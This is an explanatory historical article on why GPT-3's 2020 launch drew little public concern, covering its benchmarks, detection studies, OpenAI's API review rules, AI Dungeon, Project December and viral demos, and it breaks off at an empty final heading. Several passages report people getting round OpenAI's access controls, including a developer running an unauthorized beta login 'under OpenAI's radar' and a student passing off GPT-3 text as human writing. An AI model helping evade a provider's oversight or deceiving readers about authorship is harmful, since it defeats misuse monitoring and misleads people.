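# GPT-3's launch in 2020 and why it caused little public concern about AI

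## What GPT-3 was and what it could do in 2020

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that can write text because it has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, described it in a paper on 28 May 2020 and opened it to selected developers two weeks later, in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. It excited people who worked in technology and the press covered it widely, but it did not set off broad public alarm about AI like that seen in 2023.

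GPT-3 greatly impressed specialists but caused little public concern. One explanation is that the pandemic took up the attention and worry that people might otherwise have given to AI. The other is that the public had no product to try until OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API (an interface through which other software sends text to the model), and until November 2021 only approved applicants could use it.

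| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 May 2020 | OpenAI researchers publish the paper describing GPT-3 |
| 11 June 2020 | OpenAI opens the API in a private beta, a test release for approved applicants |
| 8 September 2020 | The Guardian publishes an essay assembled from GPT-3's output |
| 18 November 2021 | OpenAI announces open access to the API |
| 27 January 2022 | OpenAI makes versions trained to follow instructions the API's default |
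| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this to produce a sentence or a whole article. The probabilities depend on numbers in the model called parameters. During training, the model predicts the next token in text that people have already written, and the training process adjusts the parameters slightly after each error to improve the prediction.

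GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. Its predecessor, GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion, and the largest earlier model of GPT-3's type had 17 billion. OpenAI had at first withheld GPT-2 for fear of misuse, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes a larger version of GPT-2 with one change to the architecture. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from a filtered crawl of the web, with the rest from books, Wikipedia and pages collected by following links. Training took several thousand petaflop/s-days of computation (one is a day's work at a million billion operations a second), compared with tens for GPT-2.

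Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions, starting at 125 million parameters, to see how ability changed with size. As the computation used in training grew, prediction error fell along a smooth curve and scores on many practical tasks rose. This pattern struck specialists most. OpenAI and Stanford University held a workshop on the model in October 2020, and *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants found it remarkable that new abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. One participant compared the regularity of the improvement to a law of physics.

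### Setting a task by example

Before GPT-3, getting good results from a language model on a particular task usually required fine-tuning. A team collected thousands of worked examples of the task and trained the model further on them, which changed its parameters and specialised it for that task. With GPT-3, users could often skip fine-tuning and put a few examples in the prompt, the text that the model receives and continues. Researchers call this few-shot prompting. One-shot prompting uses a single example, and zero-shot prompting uses only an instruction.

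One of the paper's artificial tasks shows the effect. GPT-3 had to restore common words after a random punctuation mark or space was put between the letters, so that "succession" became "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It succeeded about 8% of the time with only an instruction, 45% with one solved example in the prompt, and about 67% with a hundred examples. The parameters stayed the same, so whatever the model picked up from the examples lasted only as long as they were in the prompt. The model could handle only 2,048 tokens at once, which typically left room for 10 to 100 examples.

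The same method worked on less mechanical tasks. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 invented words with definitions and asked for a sentence using each. One was "screeg", defined as swinging a sword at something. GPT-3 made up a past tense for it, writing that people "screeghed at each other" for several minutes and then went outside for ice cream. The researchers could not say whether GPT-3 was learning a new task on the spot or recognising a pattern from training, and they thought the answer probably differed from task to task.

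In its announcement of the API, OpenAI (2020) presented this as a new way to program, in which a developer shows the system "just a few examples" of what it should do. That was a fair description, but newcomers could find GPT-3 awkward to use because it continued text and had not yet been trained to follow requests. When the researchers gave it only the first sentence of a news story, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and wrote replies to it. To get an article, they had to include three earlier articles in the prompt to show what kind of text to write. Much of what people saw GPT-3 do in 2020 therefore depended on someone having worked out how to write the prompt.

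### Could readers tell its articles from human ones?

The paper's best evidence of fluency is an experiment with news articles. The researchers took 25 headlines and their subtitles, none of them in the training data, from the website newser.com. Each model, from the smallest to GPT-3, wrote articles of about 200 words for these headlines. To keep people from picking the best output, a program generated five versions for each headline and kept the one closest in length to the human-written article.

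Around 80 participants in the United States took the quiz for each model. Each participant read 25 articles, about half written by people and half by the model, and rated each on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle. A second version of the quiz swapped the human and machine articles, so each headline appeared with a human article in one version and a machine article in the other. The score was the percentage of correct answers, excluding "I don't know" responses, so guessing would average 50%.

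To check that participants were paying attention, the researchers gave one group articles from a deliberately bad model, a small one with extra randomness and no example articles to guide it. That group was right 86% of the time. Accuracy was 76% for the smallest ordinary model, 55% for the model just below GPT-3 in size, and 52% for GPT-3. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-3 was 49% to 54%, so the result is statistically compatible with guessing. Accuracy fell as the models grew, even though participants spent more time on each article.

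Brown and colleagues then tested longer articles, which should give a machine more chances to make mistakes. They took 12 world news stories from Reuters, averaging 569 words, and had GPT-3 write articles for comparison, averaging 498 words. They showed each article in three stages, 30 seconds apart, and added comprehension questions to make people read closely. Readers' accuracy at telling human from machine writing was 88% for the bad model and, again, 52% for GPT-3.

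Accuracy varied widely between articles. Participants correctly identified GPT-3's most convincing article, on a split in the United Methodist Church, only 12% of the time, but they identified a rambling one about the actor Joaquin Phoenix and a tuxedo 61% of the time. The 52% average reflects only whether the articles sounded like journalism, because the instructions told participants not to look anything up. GPT-3 had no information about the events behind the headlines and invented the details, so a reader with a search engine would have done better.

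OpenAI was testing its own product, but an outside group got almost the same result. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, recruited 780 online workers in the United States and gave each one five stories, local news articles or recipes to judge. People sorting GPT-2's writing from human writing were right 57.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% for GPT-3. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%. Brief training helped only a little. The best method, three practice rounds with explanations, brought accuracy to 55%.

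The reasons behind these guesses may matter more for the question of public concern. Participants in the GPT-3 groups guessed "human" two thirds of the time, although GPT-3 had written only half the texts. Participants based their guesses on spelling, grammar and style, where GPT-3 was strong, about twice as often as on content, where it was weak. One explained that AI usually has "terrible grammer". Clark and colleagues concluded that most participants underestimated or misunderstood what such models could do. Online workers are not a representative sample of the public, but they probably use computers more than most people. If even they expected clumsy prose from a machine, a good part of the public likely did too.

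Text that lay readers struggled to identify as machine-written could still be detectable by others. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) includes a comparison, using later models, in which experts averaged above 90% accuracy while amateurs stayed near chance.

### Where it failed

GPT-3 was far less reliable than its prose suggested. The scores below come from Brown and colleagues and are for few-shot prompts.

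| Task | GPT-3 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 100% | About 50% for the next-largest version |
| Three-digit addition | 80.2% | Under 10% for the next-largest version |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | 25–26% | Under 10% for the next-largest version |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | 9–10% | Under 10% for the next-largest version |
| Two-digit multiplication | 29.2% | Under 10% for the next-largest version |
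| Word analogies from a US college entrance exam | 65.2% | 57% for the average applicant, 20% for guessing |
| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4% | 50% for guessing |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.4% | No version could do it |

GPT-3 does not seem to have memorised its arithmetic. The researchers searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that GPT-3 was attempting the calculation. It was perfect on two-digit additions but got nine in ten five-digit additions wrong, and users could not tell from the tone of an answer that it might be wrong. In longer passages GPT-3 repeated itself, lost the thread and sometimes contradicted itself. It also had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

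GPT-3 was similarly uneven across academic subjects in an independent exam from September 2020. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional medicine. GPT-3 got 43.9% right, where guessing gives 25%. Online workers without special training got 34.5%, and the researchers estimated that experts would reach about 90%. GPT-3 did best in US foreign policy, at 69%. It scored 26% in college chemistry, barely above guessing, and did little better on law and moral scenarios. It could state the rule for the order of operations in arithmetic and then fail to apply it. Its confidence also differed from its actual accuracy by up to 24 percentage points in some subjects.

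Later models have long since surpassed these 2020 results, but the results describe the system people were reacting to at the time, and reasonable observers had grounds for opposite reactions. Marcus and Davis (2020) argued in *GPT-3, Bloviator* that GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about. At the October workshop, one participant called it the first system for which it was "not a dumb thing to ask whether it's AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, a machine able to learn and understand anything a human can. In the AI Index (2021), Stanford's annual survey of the field, experts asked for the most impressive advance of 2020 most often named GPT-3 and AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

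### Attention, concern and existential risk

To say that GPT-3 "caused little concern" can mean several things, and the evidence for them differs.

Attention to GPT-3 is how much people read about it, searched for it and talked about it. Someone who shared a GPT-3 poem because it was funny added to the attention but may not have been worried at all. Concern about AI in general is how worried people say they are about the technology, usually in surveys. It covers jobs, surveillance, bias and much else, and a person can be very worried about face recognition without having heard of GPT-3. Concern about existential risk is the much narrower fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

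Brown and colleagues, who made GPT-3, wrote several pages about its possible harms, covering misuse, bias and energy use. They did not discuss human extinction. The misuses they considered included disinformation, spam, phishing and fraudulent essays. They judged that the threat from low- and mid-skill actors was not immediate, because their monitoring of online forums had found no successful use of such models. On bias, they found that GPT-3 was more likely to follow 83% of the 388 occupations they tested with a word for a man than with a word for a woman. The October workshop did discuss how to align a model's objectives with human values, a problem central to many arguments about existential risk, but most of the examples that Tamkin and colleagues record are modest, such as a model that treats a wrong age as no worse than a misplaced preposition.

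A reader who followed GPT-3 closely in 2020 and took the published warnings seriously would have come away worried about fake news and prejudice. Worrying about existential risk required a further argument about what much more capable successors might do, which neither GPT-3's output nor the paper's section on harms provided. This complicates both explanations. Many more people might have noticed GPT-3 without a pandemic, or with a chatbot on every phone, but that leaves open whether they would have become more afraid of AI, and what they would have feared.

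## Who was allowed to use it, and for what

In 2020 the public could not simply go to OpenAI's website and use GPT-3. When the API launched on 11 June, VentureBeat reported that it would be free for two months and open only to "qualified customers". A few companies had already piloted it, including Reddit, the study app Quizlet and the AI companion app Replika.

### From application to live product

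Developers had to apply to OpenAI for access and join a waiting list. By 22 September 2020, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications (OpenAI, 2020). Developers who got in could type prompts into a web page, the Playground, or send them from their own code. The demonstrations that spread online that summer came from this group, who were free to experiment but could not yet offer an app to the public.

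Developers had to pass a separate review for that. On OpenAI's form, they described the app in no more than five lines, identified its users, and stated how much text a user could enter and how much GPT-3 could return. They also had to film the app in use, with at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input, and list precautions such as content filters or human checks. OpenAI usually replied within two business days with an approval, more questions or a refusal.

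A two-day review is quick, so for a company with a modest, well-defined product it was probably a smaller obstacle than the waiting list. More ambitious developers had to worry about the rules behind the review. In the developer handbook *Exploring GPT-3*, Tingiris (2021) advised them to read OpenAI's guidelines before putting much time into an app. OpenAI decided case by case, and developers had to apply to be sure of the answer.

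### Why OpenAI sold access instead of releasing the model

OpenAI eventually let anyone download GPT-2, but it offered GPT-3 through an API instead and gave three reasons. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that, it argued, hardly anyone except bigger companies could have used a download. Finally, OpenAI could cut off people who misused an API, but it couldn't take back a model they had already downloaded.

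The point about cost was fair. Even GPT-2, less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3, needed a graphics card costing $7,000 to $10,000 to run at home, according to the game designer Jason Rohrer in an interview with CodeNewbie. With an API, a small firm could pay only for the text it used. But revenue and safety were both reasons to keep the model in-house, so OpenAI's decision to do so is weak evidence of how dangerous it thought GPT-3 was.

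On 22 September 2020, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in the company, for use in Microsoft's own products and services. OpenAI said the deal would not affect anyone else's access to the API. The license gave Microsoft more than API access and let it build GPT-3 into software that people already used, but it gave the public no new way to try the model directly.

### Open-ended applications and chatbots

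The review looked closely at how much freedom an app gave its users. In a Q&A updated on 18 September 2020, OpenAI wrote that open-ended applications were "especially susceptible to misuse". It defined them as applications that allow "frictionless generation of large amounts of customizable text via arbitrary prompts". This definition covers a text box that returns pages of prose on any subject, but not a tool that summarises customer reviews, because its users have little say in what GPT-3 writes about. OpenAI suggested making apps safer by having a person check the output, restricting who could use the app, capping the length of the text or keeping it to certain topics.

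In its guidance to developers, OpenAI disallowed open-ended conversational AI, which includes general-purpose chatbots almost by definition. It considered the risk too high that people would become attached to the bot, misuse it or ask it for medical or legal advice.

The developer of Raven, an experimental chatbot, quoted OpenAI's detailed rules in *Safety guidance*, a thread on the company's developer forum. OpenAI occasionally approved bots for social conversation if the developer could reliably hold them to a few specified topics. It did not allow flirtatious, romantic or sexual bots, and it set a "very high bar" for general friendship bots. A reply in the same thread, apparently from OpenAI's staff, called open-ended chatbots "a disallowed use case". This was stricter than the quoted rules, but the difference probably mattered little in practice, since a bot held to a few topics would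 not have been open-ended.

Narrow bots were treated differently. In *Are we allowed to create public-facing (custom trained) support chat bots*, Christiaan asked about a technical support bot for a company's website and was told that other developers had already built such bots and that this one would only need to go through review.

The forum threads are undated, but the replies about Raven refer to the "use case guidelines", a name OpenAI dropped in November 2021, so the chatbot rules were probably in force before then. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) gives firm dates for most of the other changes.

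| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 18 September 2020 | OpenAI updates the answers that warn about open-ended applications |
| 26 February 2021 | OpenAI clarifies that it does not permit generators of tweets or Instagram posts |
| 12 March 2021 | OpenAI adds detailed requirements for uses that it decides case by case |
| 15 November 2021 | OpenAI adds content guidelines and renames the document "Usage guidelines" |
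| 18 November 2021 | OpenAI ends the waiting list but keeps the review of apps |
| 25 October 2022 | Developers no longer have to wait for approval after submitting an app |
| 9 November 2022 | Developers no longer have to register their apps |

### The apps that got through

Even under these rules, more than 300 apps were running on GPT-3 by 25 March 2021, and the API was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). Tens of thousands of developers were using the API, many of them without a traditional background in AI or software engineering.

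OpenAI mostly showcased specialised uses. Viable, a company that analyses customer feedback, used GPT-3 to summarise complaints. Algolia, a search company, used it to search a broadcaster's news archive for answers to questions such as why volcanoes erupt. Fable Studio's use was more conversational. It used GPT-3 to generate dialogue for Lucy, a character from a children's story by Neil Gaiman and Dave McKean, so that she could chat with people.

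People could use apps like these without learning that they ran on GPT-3. In *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?*, Harish wanted to tell users only that a product contained "AI", and was told this was fine. Developers did not have to name GPT-3 or OpenAI as long as they did not mislead users into thinking that a person had written the text. The 4.5 billion words a day are therefore evidence of heavy use, but give little indication of how many people knew they had encountered GPT-3.

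### AI Dungeon and Replika

The best-known way for the public to use GPT-3 was AI Dungeon, a game in which the player types any action and a language model writes what happens next. Its creator, Nick Walton, released it in December 2019 using GPT-2, and 100,000 people played it in the first week. His company, Latitude, then got early access to GPT-3. In July 2020, after several weeks of work with OpenAI, Latitude launched a GPT-3 version called Dragon for paying players.

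The game had more than one million monthly users that August, according to Publishers Weekly (2020), and 1.5 million by early 2021, according to TechBuzz News, which described it as one of the only ways for a novice to try GPT-3. Those totals include all players, but Dragon cost $10 a month, so probably far fewer people used it.

A game in which players can type whatever they like fits poorly with OpenAI's warning about open-ended applications. But Simonite (2021) reported in Wired, in *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*, that OpenAI used the game in its marketing as an example of what the technology could do.

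Many Dragon players knew they were paying for GPT-3. Some told Walton during testing that they would pay just to keep using the new model. One player, Emily Bellavia, used the game to write a fantasy novel and credited it on the title page to "Dragon", an AI derived from GPT-3. People without API access also used the game to find out what GPT-3 could do. This worried Walton, who wrote on Twitter as nickwalton00 (2020) that the game was a poor test of the model. Latitude had trained the model further on text adventures and gave it only about the last 1,000 tokens of the story. When a player started with a custom prompt, GPT-2 wrote the first passage, so some people who thought they were judging GPT-3 were judging its predecessor. Latitude had set the game up this way to stop people from using it as a back door to OpenAI's API.

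Players' impressions varied. The AI researcher Janelle Shane had played the original game as a goose, and when she tried again in July 2020 she found it much better at remembering that she had wings and a beak. Laura Smith, an editor at California magazine, used the game to write a short story and was mostly disappointed. In her story, a character in a full body cast turned around to look behind him. When she asked another character who he was, she got replies like "I think you know who I am". She had to keep pressing the redo button. But she was moved by one line, in which a lonely man says "Goodnight, my love" to his robot.

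Both women were judging how well GPT-3 told stories. False statements do no harm in a fantasy adventure, and nobody playing one expects help with a tax form or an essay. Even a keen player could learn little about what the same model might do at work or in school.

Replika took part in the pilot before the API launched, which would make it an early case of GPT-3 in a consumer chat app. But its participation does not show how much of the app's conversation came from GPT-3, how many users received those replies or whether they knew. OpenAI's chatbot rules also made it difficult to offer an artificial friend like Replika.

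### Project December

For about a year, anyone could use a general GPT-3 chatbot for $5. Jason Rohrer built it in August 2020, though he wasn't authorized to use GPT-3. *The Jessica Simulation* (Fagone, 2021), published in the San Francisco Chronicle, reports that a Twitter follower had sent him a login for the private beta.

GPT-3 only continued text, so when given a dialogue it would often write the human's next line as well as its own. Rohrer's software removed the extra text and blocked the bot from repeating its last message or echoing the user's. GPT-3 could also go off topic when it wrote at length. Rohrer's example was a recipe for banana cream pie that might start sensibly and end with a ground-up mouse. In a chat, the user stepped in every sentence or two, which kept the model on topic.

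Users could talk to ready-made characters such as Samantha, a friendly companion, or create their own with a short description and a sample line of speech. They also chose between GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-3 was expensive because OpenAI charged for both input and output text, and the software had to send the conversation so far with every new message. If the service had been free, Rohrer would have had to pay OpenAI himself, and he knew that AI Dungeon's free demos had cost as much as $20,000 a month. At his prices, the $5 for an account bought around 160 replies from GPT-3. Each bot had a fixed lifespan, after which it "died" and the chat ended.

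In September 2020 Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian writer, used Project December to simulate his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, who had died eight years earlier. He gave it a paragraph about her and a sample of her old messages. The first conversation lasted ten hours, with breaks for sleep. The bot made obvious mistakes, calling her sister "our daughter" and inventing the childhood nickname "General Skankapop", but these reminded him how confused Jessica had been near the end of her life. Over the following months he felt calmer, which he attributed partly to the bot.

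The service had attracted little attention until the Chronicle published this story in July 2021, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021). Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity to meet the new demand. Within days of the article, OpenAI raised concerns that users could train bots to be racist or overtly sexual. It wanted him to make changes, including installing automated monitoring, and began to cut him off when he refused. On 1 September he posted an email from OpenAI that he called Samantha's "death sentence". According to Gadgets 360 (2021), ten days later he warned other developers to stop using the API and claimed that OpenAI was searching prompts for the name "Samantha" and closing any matching accounts.

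Project December let some members of the public chat with GPT-3 before ChatGPT. But it is a poor test of how much public interest a chatbot could have generated, because it was obscure, expensive to use for long and, by Rohrer's own account, possible only by "flying under OpenAI's radar".

It also hints at what people might have worried about if more of them had used GPT-3. Rohrer told Fagone that GPT-3 felt like "the first machine with a soul". One character on his site was an evil AI that regarded humans as cockroaches and wanted to destroy them, yet he thought the danger of such a system escaping human control was too remote to need discussing. He worried instead about whether a simulated person could suffer, and whether OpenAI had any business policing what adults typed into their own computers.

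### Were the limits justified?

In another forum thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a developer also complained that the rules had changed halfway through the building of an app, which was no longer allowed. The developer argued that a chatbot playing a character in a game could not mislead anyone about the real world, and suspected that OpenAI had banned "non-platonic" bots merely to avoid bad publicity. The reply listed risks such as false medical information, racist or sexist persuasion, encouragement of self-harm and incitement to violence.

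Some of those risks were easy to demonstrate. A third participant had built a general knowledge bot without content filters. It gave good answers about where to go in Hawaii, but when asked whether using a particular racist word was racist, it said no, and it gave the same answer to variations on the question.

AI Dungeon is the strongest evidence for OpenAI's side, and it weakens the argument that fiction is harmless. Utah Business reported that OpenAI learned some players were using the model to produce what could count as child sexual abuse material. In April 2021 Latitude introduced automatic flagging, with people checking some of the results. In a statement to Wired, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that some moderation decisions were difficult "but not this one". Players were furious at what they considered an invasion of privacy, and one reported that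 the system had flagged a mention of an "8-year-old laptop".

Privacy was also Rohrer's best argument. He described talking to a bot as the most private conversation possible, because no other person is involved, and monitoring would have ended that privacy. But OpenAI had justified the API partly by saying it let the company stop misuse, and the company could hardly do that without some way of knowing how people used it.

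His claim that it was "laughable" to call such chatbots dangerous is less convincing. OpenAI had raised the example of a depressed user who asks a bot whether to commit suicide and gets a yes. GPT-3 was unreliable enough to make that a reasonable worry. Barbeau, who had long struggled with anxiety and depression, seems to have benefited from his conversations, but one good outcome is weak evidence that such chatbots are safe. Jessica's sister Amanda doubted that this was a healthy way to grieve, and asked what would happen to someone who came to depend on a bot and then lost access to it. Cutting off the service exposed its users to that risk too.

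On balance, OpenAI had good reasons to review apps, filter their output and refuse sexual content involving minors. The case for keeping out nearly all general chatbots was weaker. It rested mostly on predictions about how people would behave, which the restrictions made difficult to check. OpenAI had said it wanted to learn from how people used its systems. Developers could also use a less capable model instead. By the summer of 2021, Rohrer had connected Project December to GPT-J, an open-source alternative.

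### How the limits came off

On 18 November 2021 OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list, and developers in supported countries could sign up and start at once. It attributed the change to progress on safety, including models that followed instructions better and a free content filter. This opened the Playground to far more people, but OpenAI still reviewed apps before they went live and prohibited several kinds of content, including adult material, political campaigning and spam.

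Developers had to wait for approval until 25 October 2022. Two weeks later OpenAI stopped requiring them to register their apps, and relied on automated and manual checks to catch violations. Altman later remarked that nobody had built a chatbot on the API, but OpenAI had rejected such products for much of the time the API had been available. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released its own open-ended chatbot.

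## How demonstrations spread among technologists

GPT-3 drew little attention when OpenAI published its paper in May 2020. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen said that the announcement "appears to have sunk almost without a trace". The excitement began in mid-July, when OpenAI was letting more people off its waiting list and they started posting on Twitter what they had made with the model.

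### A web page from a sentence

One of the first demonstrations to go viral came from Sharif Shameem, a programmer who had dropped out of university to start a company. In Latent Space's interview *The AI Founder Gene*, he recalled seeing a post that claimed OpenAI had just released AGI. The post was on the private forum of Y Combinator, a startup investor that Altman used to run. Shameem asked on Twitter whether anyone could get him access to the model. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, replied within hours, and Shameem was using it that afternoon.

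He started with an imaginary conversation with Steve Jobs. Then he typed the first line of a function in JavaScript, a programming language used on most websites, and GPT-3 wrote the rest. The code worked. To test more code, he had to copy each result into an editor, run it and reload a page, so he stayed up all night building a tool to do this for him. When he typed a description, the tool sent it to GPT-3, and his browser displayed the resulting code as buttons and text.

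GPT-3 needed more than a description, so Shameem put a few examples in the prompt to show the pattern he wanted, as he explained in *On Curiosity*, a conference talk (Shameem, 2025). When he posted the tool on 13 July, he wrote that two examples had been enough, according to tweets collected by AIhub, a website about AI research. The tool failed on tables because their code exceeded a limit of 512 tokens.

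One of his descriptions was "a button that looks like a watermelon", according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*. In another demonstration he asked for the Google logo, a search box and two light grey buttons, and got a copy of Google's home page. The page's code was too long for GPT-3 to write in one go, so his software sent three prompts at the same time and joined the results.

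Business Insider reported that Shameem had trained GPT-3 on code from sites such as GitHub. This was probably a misunderstanding, since ordinary beta users could not train the model. The report also obscured that nobody had built GPT-3 to design web pages. Shameem recalls OpenAI researchers telling him they hadn't known it could produce working code of this kind.

He recorded a 30-second clip, posted it and went to bed after about 20 hours awake. He recalls that it had 20,000 likes and 100,000 views when he woke up. On 17 July he posted a second clip, which showed a working app. One of his early apps displayed a bank balance, with buttons to add $3 or take away $5. Because of a bug, the button for giving away all your money also cleared your debts.

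Programmers were impressed and a little uneasy. John Carmack, who pioneered 3D graphics in video games, wrote that the discovery that GPT-3 could sort of write code "does generate a slight shiver". A web developer, in a forum post titled *If any of you are on Twitter and following the tech trends*, called the second clip amazing but said it was "freaking me out", because there might soon be little left to do but adjust the styling. Another developer replied that eight years of tools that were supposed to make the job obsolete had only brought more work. Shameem told Business Insider that GPT-3 would increase the number of programmers. They were arguing about their jobs, and none of them mentioned humans losing control of AI.

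### What else people made

Within a few weeks there were dozens of demonstrations. Dynamically Typed's *One month in, GPT-3-powered OpenAI API demos take the web by storm*, a newsletter issue from July, sorted many of them by type. The main kinds were:

- Code and design. Besides Shameem's tools, there was a plugin by Jordan Singer that mocked up app screens from a description, and one by Amjad Masad that explained what a piece of code did.
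- Fiction and imitation. The artist Mario Klingemann gave GPT-3 a title, the name of the humorist Jerome K. Jerome and the word "It", and got a story about Londoners' fascination with Twitter. Arram Sabeti had it write songs called "Harry Potter" in the styles of Lil Wayne and Taylor Swift.
- Rewriting. Francis Jervis turned a complaint about a mouldy apartment into legal language, in which the "plaintiff's dwelling was infested with toxic and allergenic mold spores".
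- Spreadsheets. Someone made a function that filled in cells using GPT-3. Ness Labs' *GPT-3 and the future of human productivity* described it as pulling information from the web, but GPT-3 had no web access and could only produce what its training made likely.
- Search. On 19 July Paras Chopra posted a search engine that answered a question and gave a web address as its source. GPT-3 wrote both the answer and the address. He called the result "MIND BLOWINGLY good".

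### Why they stayed mostly in one circle

OpenAI gained about 16,000 Twitter followers between the May paper and mid-July, 5,000 of them in the last five days of that period, according to The Business of Business. The jump was sudden but small for a worldwide social network. About 2,600 people joined the waiting list for Chopra's search engine, far fewer than were playing AI Dungeon.

GPT-3 was in private beta, so only people with access could make demonstrations, and they tended to know each other. Delip Rao, a machine learning researcher, wrote in *GPT-3 and A Typology of Hype* that GPT-3 had gone viral "at least in Tech Twitter". Most of the early videos he saw came from people who had been through Y Combinator, though he said he had no data on this. He compared the private beta to a nightclub's velvet rope, with people who got in eager to post screenshots, even of things others had already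 posted many times. Rao suspected that OpenAI had planned this, letting trusted users do its advertising.

People also needed some technical knowledge to see why the results mattered. Shameem thought his clip spread because viewers could see a page appear, which is easier to appreciate than code in a terminal. But the result, a watermelon-coloured button, looked unimpressive. A programmer would know that making one this way normally took hand-written code or a system trained for the purpose, and that GPT-3 had needed only two examples. Someone who had never built a website might reasonably have assumed that computers could already do this.

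Everyone else saw results that someone had selected. Gwern spent much of June getting GPT-3 to write poems and parodies. In his collection of its creative writing, he estimated that one in every three to five attempts was worth showing once he had a good prompt, compared with one in every 50 to 100 poems from GPT-2. The AI researcher Janelle Shane said she also filtered out offensive material as best she could before posting. Rao advised treating the videos as an upper limit on what the technology could do.

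Outsiders had few ways to check the demonstrations. Raphaël Millière, a philosopher at Columbia University, used AI Dungeon to get GPT-3 to reply to philosophers' essays about it. He disclosed that he had replaced some sentences with later attempts and published only the two most interesting replies. In comments quoted in Synced's *As Its GPT-3 Model Wows the World*, he wrote that a serious assessment needed the API and many trials per task, but that most researchers had no access. Gary Marcus, one of GPT-3's best-known critics, had repeatedly asked for access without success.

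Some developers tried to open their GPT-3 tools to the public. Mckay Wrigley took three hours to build Learn From Anyone, a site where visitors could ask Steve Jobs about product design or Shakespeare about writing. It was offline by 20 July while OpenAI carried out a security review, according to Tech Brew's *GPT-3 Generates Hype in Closed Beta*. Shameem posted a sign-up form for his tool, but one of the hosts who later interviewed him reported signing up and never getting access.

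Examples of GPT-3's output also spread beyond technologists. By 15 July people were posting them on MetaFilter, a general discussion site, and the next day a user there linked to a Twitter thread with more (MetaFilter, *The GPT-3 in Your MFA*, 2020). Press coverage followed within days. *GPT-3* (Dale, 2020), an article for specialists in language technology, describes the coverage as far beyond what a technical advance in the field would normally get. Many people outside technology could therefore have heard of GPT-3 that summer, but far fewer could have tried it themselves.

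### Liam Porr's blog

Liam Porr, a computer science student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to show that GPT-3 could pass for a human writer. He had applied for access but had not received it, so he wrote a script, which a PhD student with access ran for him. Porr supplied a headline and an introduction, and GPT-3 produced several versions of the rest. He picked one and pasted it into a blog under the name "adolos". He said it took only a couple of hours to get from the idea to the first successful post.

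He said GPT-3 was good at "pretty language" but not at being logical, so he chose productivity and self-help as his subjects, because readers do not expect a rigorous argument there. He modelled his headlines on others that were already doing well. The first post, "Feeling unproductive? Maybe you should stop overthinking", reached first place on Hacker News, a forum run by Y Combinator and popular with programmers.

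Porr kept this up for two weeks, posting nearly every day. He reported 26,000 visitors and about 60 subscribers. On 3 August he published a post he had written himself, "What I would do with GPT-3 if I had no ethics", and confessed on his own blog the same day. He said only one person had noticed, but three or four of the dozens of people who commented on Hacker News had also suspected a machine. Other users voted their comments down.

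Porr's own worry was modest. He expected a flood of mediocre articles because they had become so easy to produce. He later prompted GPT-3 for the Guardian's essay, and in September he relaunched the blog as a newsletter about uses of the technology. In one of its first issues, he asked whether GPT-3 could replace a developer, under the subtitle "Twitter hype is at it again" (Porr 2020, *Nothing but Words* archive).

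Many technology sites reported that the blog had fooled thousands of people. TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* objected that 26,000 visits showed only that people had clicked on headlines, which Porr had written. The Hacker News post had 198 points and 71 comments, but only one of the 22 comment threads approved of what the article said. Most of the others were about users' own struggles with productivity. People may have upvoted the post for the conversation, and downvoted the comments voicing suspicion because those were rude or off topic. Readers who found the writing poor could have left without commenting. The other posts got few shares, and many of the accounts sharing the first one were bots that repost whatever is popular on Hacker News.

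These are good objections, but TechTalks was less convincing when it suggested that Porr might have secretly edited the text. It pointed to a sentence that began "Since I've started this blog", which it thought GPT-3 could not have written without knowing where the text would appear. But Porr wrote the introductions, which could easily have shown that the text was for a blog, and the phrase is common on blogs anyway.

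Porr could not measure how well GPT-3 had done because he had no human-written article under the same headline for comparison. The quizzes described earlier had that kind of control, and they are much better evidence that people struggled to recognise GPT-3's writing. The blog does show that GPT-3's text could pass without much challenge on a forum where many readers knew about AI. But until Porr confessed, most visitors probably thought they had read an ordinary self-help post, so their visits added almost nothing to public attention to AI.

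### Attempts to calm the excitement

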